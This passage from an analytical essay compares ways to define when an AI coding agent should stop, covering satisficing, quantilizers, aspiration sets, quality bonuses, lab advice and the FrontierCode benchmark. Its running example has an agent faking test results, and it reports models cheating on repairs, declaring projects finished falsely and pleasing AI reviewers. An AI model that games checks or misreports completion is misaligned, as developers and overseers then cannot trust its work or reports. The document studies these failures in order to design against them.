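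Suppose the coding agent's program has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault that would make it fail the final assessment, and each full check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first check raises the chance of success by 4.5 percentage points, the second by 0.45 and the third by 0.045. If the agent's objective penalizes each check as much as a loss of 0.1 percentage points of success, the agent stops after two. If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, it stops after five, and if there is no penalty, it never stops.

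Even a tiny downside to further checking is therefore enough to make the agent stop, but only if its objective counts that downside. For example, repeated tests may slow down a server that other people need, but this won't stop an agent whose objective ignores those people.

A deadline can also remove an agent's reason to keep checking its work. If success depends only on the state of the program at noon, no check after noon can raise the chance of success. An objective to finish "as soon as possible" doesn't have this effect, because an agent that finishes quickly can still keep verifying that it has finished. However, a deadline doesn't limit how many computers the agent uses before noon.

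### When an agent checks and when it gets careless

A Go engine compares moves by their estimated win rates, which are too noisy to reveal very small differences. An agent that reasons about its work, like Bostrom's, can conclude that another check might help and can't hurt, without measuring how much it would help. Go also limits how much an engine can do to secure a win, because the engine makes one move a turn and the game ends.

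What the objective measures also matters. Tests don't check whether code is readable, so an agent could run them a hundred times and still leave the code in a mess.

| | Work is free for the agent | Work has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Work that raises the measured chance of success** | Continues without limit | Continues until the next step gains less than it costs |
| **Work that improves only unmeasured quality** | The objective doesn't decide | The agent skips it |

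The bottom row shows slack play. If the objective doesn't penalize work, the agent scores the same whether or not it tidies the code, so it may do either depending on its habits. If the objective does penalize work, the agent scores higher by leaving the code untidy. A developer who adds a penalty to prevent endless checking therefore makes the agent more likely to neglect any quality the criterion doesn't measure.

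In theory, an ideal maximiser would keep checking its work endlessly, but so far there is little sign of this in language models. Most of the problems that developers report near the end of a task involve models stopping too soon.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes its appeal. Suppose an agent values every paperclip equally and has a target of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected total is nine, so it can stop making paperclips and counting the ones it has.

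Armstrong objects that a satisficer that can modify itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser's expected utility is at least as high as the satisficer's, so the change meets the satisficer's standard. Building a second agent that maximises would meet it too. Satisficing therefore permits these steps, but the argument doesn't establish that a satisficer would take them.

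A satisficer has no preference among options that meet its standard. Suppose the coding agent accepts anything with an average score of at least 0.6 under the fraction rule. The partial fix qualifies at 0.85, but so does faking the result at 0.70. Raising the standard to 0.8 rules out faking. Under the pass-or-fail rule, only faking meets a standard of 0.5. A satisficer can stop after a reasonable number of checks, but whether it behaves well depends on which options meet the standard.

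People usually settle for good enough because looking further takes time and effort. An agent that includes effort in the utility it maximises will stop checking when the next check isn't worth the effort. It also has less reason to turn itself into an agent that ignores effort.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits how unusual an agent's behaviour can become. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, illustrates the need for such a limit with an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only money, the agent doesn't avoid plans that might cause a crash.

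A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, such as the range of actions a competent person might take in its position. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 10%. Suppose that programmers in the coding agent's position would submit the partial fix 70% of the time, report the problem 15% of the time, rewrite the program 14% of the time and fake the result 1% of the time. If scoring is pass-or-fail, with no credit for a report, faking the result ranks highest and rewriting the program ranks second.

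| Share the agent draws from | Fakes | Rewrites | Submits the partial fix or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| Top 50% | 2% | 28% | 70% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Top 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that draws from the top share q takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If actions can cause harm but never undo it, the agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. The bound also addresses both earlier worries, because people who have finished a repair almost never seize a data centre to check it again, or build a maximiser to do it for them.

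The guarantee depends on a good base distribution, and a language model that has learned to cheat would be a poor source of one. If it cheated 54% of the time, as GPT-5 did on those contradictory repairs, drawing from the top half would produce only fakes. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent makes many separate choices. Ten choices in a row, each from the top half, could make a harmful sequence 1,024 times as likely. The designer can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan at once, but then needs a base distribution over whole plans. A quantilizer may also fail at a job that people rarely manage, because the actions that would work are too rare for it to find.

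### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators drop maximisation altogether. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent whose goal is to bring the expected totals of one or more measures into an acceptable range, called an *aspiration set*. One of the paper's examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

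With a single measure, the method works like this:

1. For every state and action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still achieve.
2. It chooses a candidate action by any method the designer likes.
3. If that action would take the expected total outside the acceptable range, the agent mixes it with a second action that pulls in the other direction. It sets the probabilities so that the average falls inside the range.
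4. After acting, it works out a suitable range for the new state and repeats the process.

Dima and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture always exists if the original aspiration is achievable and the agent has suitable reference policies, which it uses to estimate what is possible. The designer can use the free choice in step 2 for safety, for example by having the agent prefer actions close to those of a trusted default policy, or avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety measures too, and suggest choosing at random in a way that favours safer actions. They argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

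The coding agent's aspiration could be to pass between 16 and 18 tests on average, which the partial fix does. But a different rewrite, with an 80% chance of passing all 20 tests and a 20% chance of passing 5, would also pass 17 on average. The guarantee covers only averages, so it doesn't rule out gambling. A designer can add a preference for low variance, or define the aspiration by the probabilities of events, such as at least a 50% chance of a full pass and at most a 1% chance of faking.

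That combination is impossible in the example, because with a 1% chance of faking, the agent can't raise its chance of a full pass above 10.6%. The agent can discover this before it acts, since the method begins by calculating what is achievable. A developer could make the agent report that it is blocked whenever no honest plan meets the aspiration, instead of resorting to desperate play.

An aspiration can have an upper limit as well as a lower one, which matters when the agent is ahead. If the target is a 95% to 99% chance of success, the agent has no reason to keep checking until it reaches 99.99%. However, when a candidate action would do better than the range allows, the agent mixes in a worse one, which is slack play by design. Few developers would want that in a repair job. With only a lower limit, the agent starts as a satisficer, but its range can narrow as it goes on, so Dima and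 colleagues expect it to avoid maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

The method needs a model of the environment with known probabilities, a finite number of states and no way to return to an earlier state. A software project meets none of these conditions. The agent's model would also have to identify fakes, which is the hard part of the coding example. Dima and colleagues tested one step of the method, the search for reference policies, on small random environments, and report promising early results from learning the policies with a single measure.

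### A small bonus with a ceiling

Engine programmers found a simpler and better-tested answer. A small bonus for quality, like the capped score term in KataGo's utility, can break ties between options that are equally likely to succeed. The coding agent could earn 1 for passing every test, plus up to 0.1 for clear and compact code if the tests pass. It would then tidy a finished program, but it would never lower its chance of passing from 100% to below about 91% to do so.

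This bonus has no effect on an agent that is behind, because the agent gets it only for a full pass. If the developer also gives it for failed attempts, the rule becomes a mixed one like the one in the example. If the secondary term is the fraction of tests passed, its weight must be above 0.19 for the agent to prefer the partial fix to the rewrite.

The rules of Go define the margin, and an engine can't alter the count. But a reviewer has to judge the quality of code, often with the help of another language model, and an agent may learn to please the reviewer without improving the code. A ceiling limits how much the agent can gain from this but doesn't remove the incentive.

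### What laboratories advise

AI laboratories give developers some of the same advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for a model that newer ones have replaced, recommends giving the model a target outcome, success criteria, constraints and context, and letting it choose how to proceed. The guide discusses stopping conditions alongside these prompts. Elsewhere, OpenAI also recommends specifying allowed side effects and rules about evidence. In the coding example, the developer could forbid changes to the tests and require the full test output with any claim of success.

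Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. In response, the company added resets to the *harness*, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. Anthropic cites the resets as an example of how a harness can rely on assumptions about a model's weaknesses that can become outdated as models improve.

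*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's engineering advice, lists two related failures. An agent that takes over a project sometimes sees that earlier agents have made progress and declares the whole project finished. Agents also mark features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

Overconfidence could explain these failures. According to *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, agents rate their own work too highly, particularly on matters of taste such as design. Anthropic describes a system for coding sessions lasting several hours that divides the work between a planner, a generator and a separate evaluator. The evaluator, rather than the generator, can then decide whether the work is finished. Some developers instead use scripts that keep an agent running, which prevents it from stopping too early but also from stopping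 at the right time.

This advice comes from companies that observe their own models closely, but it doesn't include controlled comparisons showing how often each remedy works.

### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge the work

A project's maintainers decide whether to *merge* a proposed change (add it to the project's code). FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, uses their standard for merging as its completion criterion. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers wrote the tasks and grading rules for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

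Each rule is either a *blocker*, whose violation would stop a maintainer from merging the change, or a lesser mark of quality, such as readability. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise earns a weighted share of all the points.

One task asks the agent to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, so ordinary tests of the output couldn't detect the difference. But if someone later changed the function, the change would affect only the first line. The solution failed a blocker and scored zero.

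To keep an agent from doing too much, rules can limit which files it changes and how many lines it adds. An agent that rewrites unrelated code to be safe can then lose the whole score. Another rule requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original, broken program, which excludes tests that pass whatever the code does.

The graded part can give an agent that is ahead a reason to keep improving its work. Suppose its program has a 95% chance of clearing the blockers and would then score 0.6. An hour of tidying would raise that score to 0.9, but the risk of introducing a mistake would lower the chance of clearing the blockers to 93%. Under pass-or-fail grading, the agent leaves the code alone because tidying lowers its chance of passing, whereas under merge-based grading it tidies the code because that raises its expected score from 0.57 to 0.84.

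For an agent that is behind, the rewrite is still the best honest option. If the three failing tests in the coding example are blockers, the partial fix and an honest report both score zero. But faking should be harder. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the graders use held-out tests, which the agent can't see. The designers also tried to cheat their own rules by acting as lazy or hostile programmers, and had Cognition's agent, Devin, look for loopholes. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. If better grading cut the fake's chance of success by the same proportion, from 70% to 13%, an honest report worth 0.2 would beat it even without a penalty. That figure is only an illustration, because a deliberate fake may be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake.

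Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark with 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the instructions describe a bug that also exists in a similar part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The stricter criteria may have exposed differences between the models that the previous version missed, but the new tasks are also larger, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the criteria.

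FrontierCode measures finished work. Its results don't show whether agents would behave differently if they trained on its scoring rule or knew about it.

### A criterion for the coding agent

A developer could combine these ideas for the agent with 20 tests. The evidence for the parts varies a great deal.

| Part of the criterion | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent may stop and report a problem, or submit a fix that it labels incomplete | Experiments in which language models cheated or invented answers less when they had an honest alternative |
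| The instructions forbid changing the tests | Experiments with language models, though strict instructions worked much better on short puzzles than on large repairs |
| A separate evaluator decides whether the work is finished | Reports from developers |
| Passing programs earn a little more for quality | Analogy with Go engines, where similar bonuses reduced wasted points |
| A report earns 0.2, and a detected fake loses at least 1.7 | Calculation from assumed values and detection rates |
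| Further checks have a small cost, or a fixed time limit | Theory about ideal maximisers |

The developer can write the first two parts into the instructions, and the harness can provide the evaluator and the time limit. But a language model that reads "a report earns 0.2" may give the number no weight. The developer would probably need to train the agent to respond to the scores, then test whether it gambles, reports or fakes when it has 17 tests passing and little time left.
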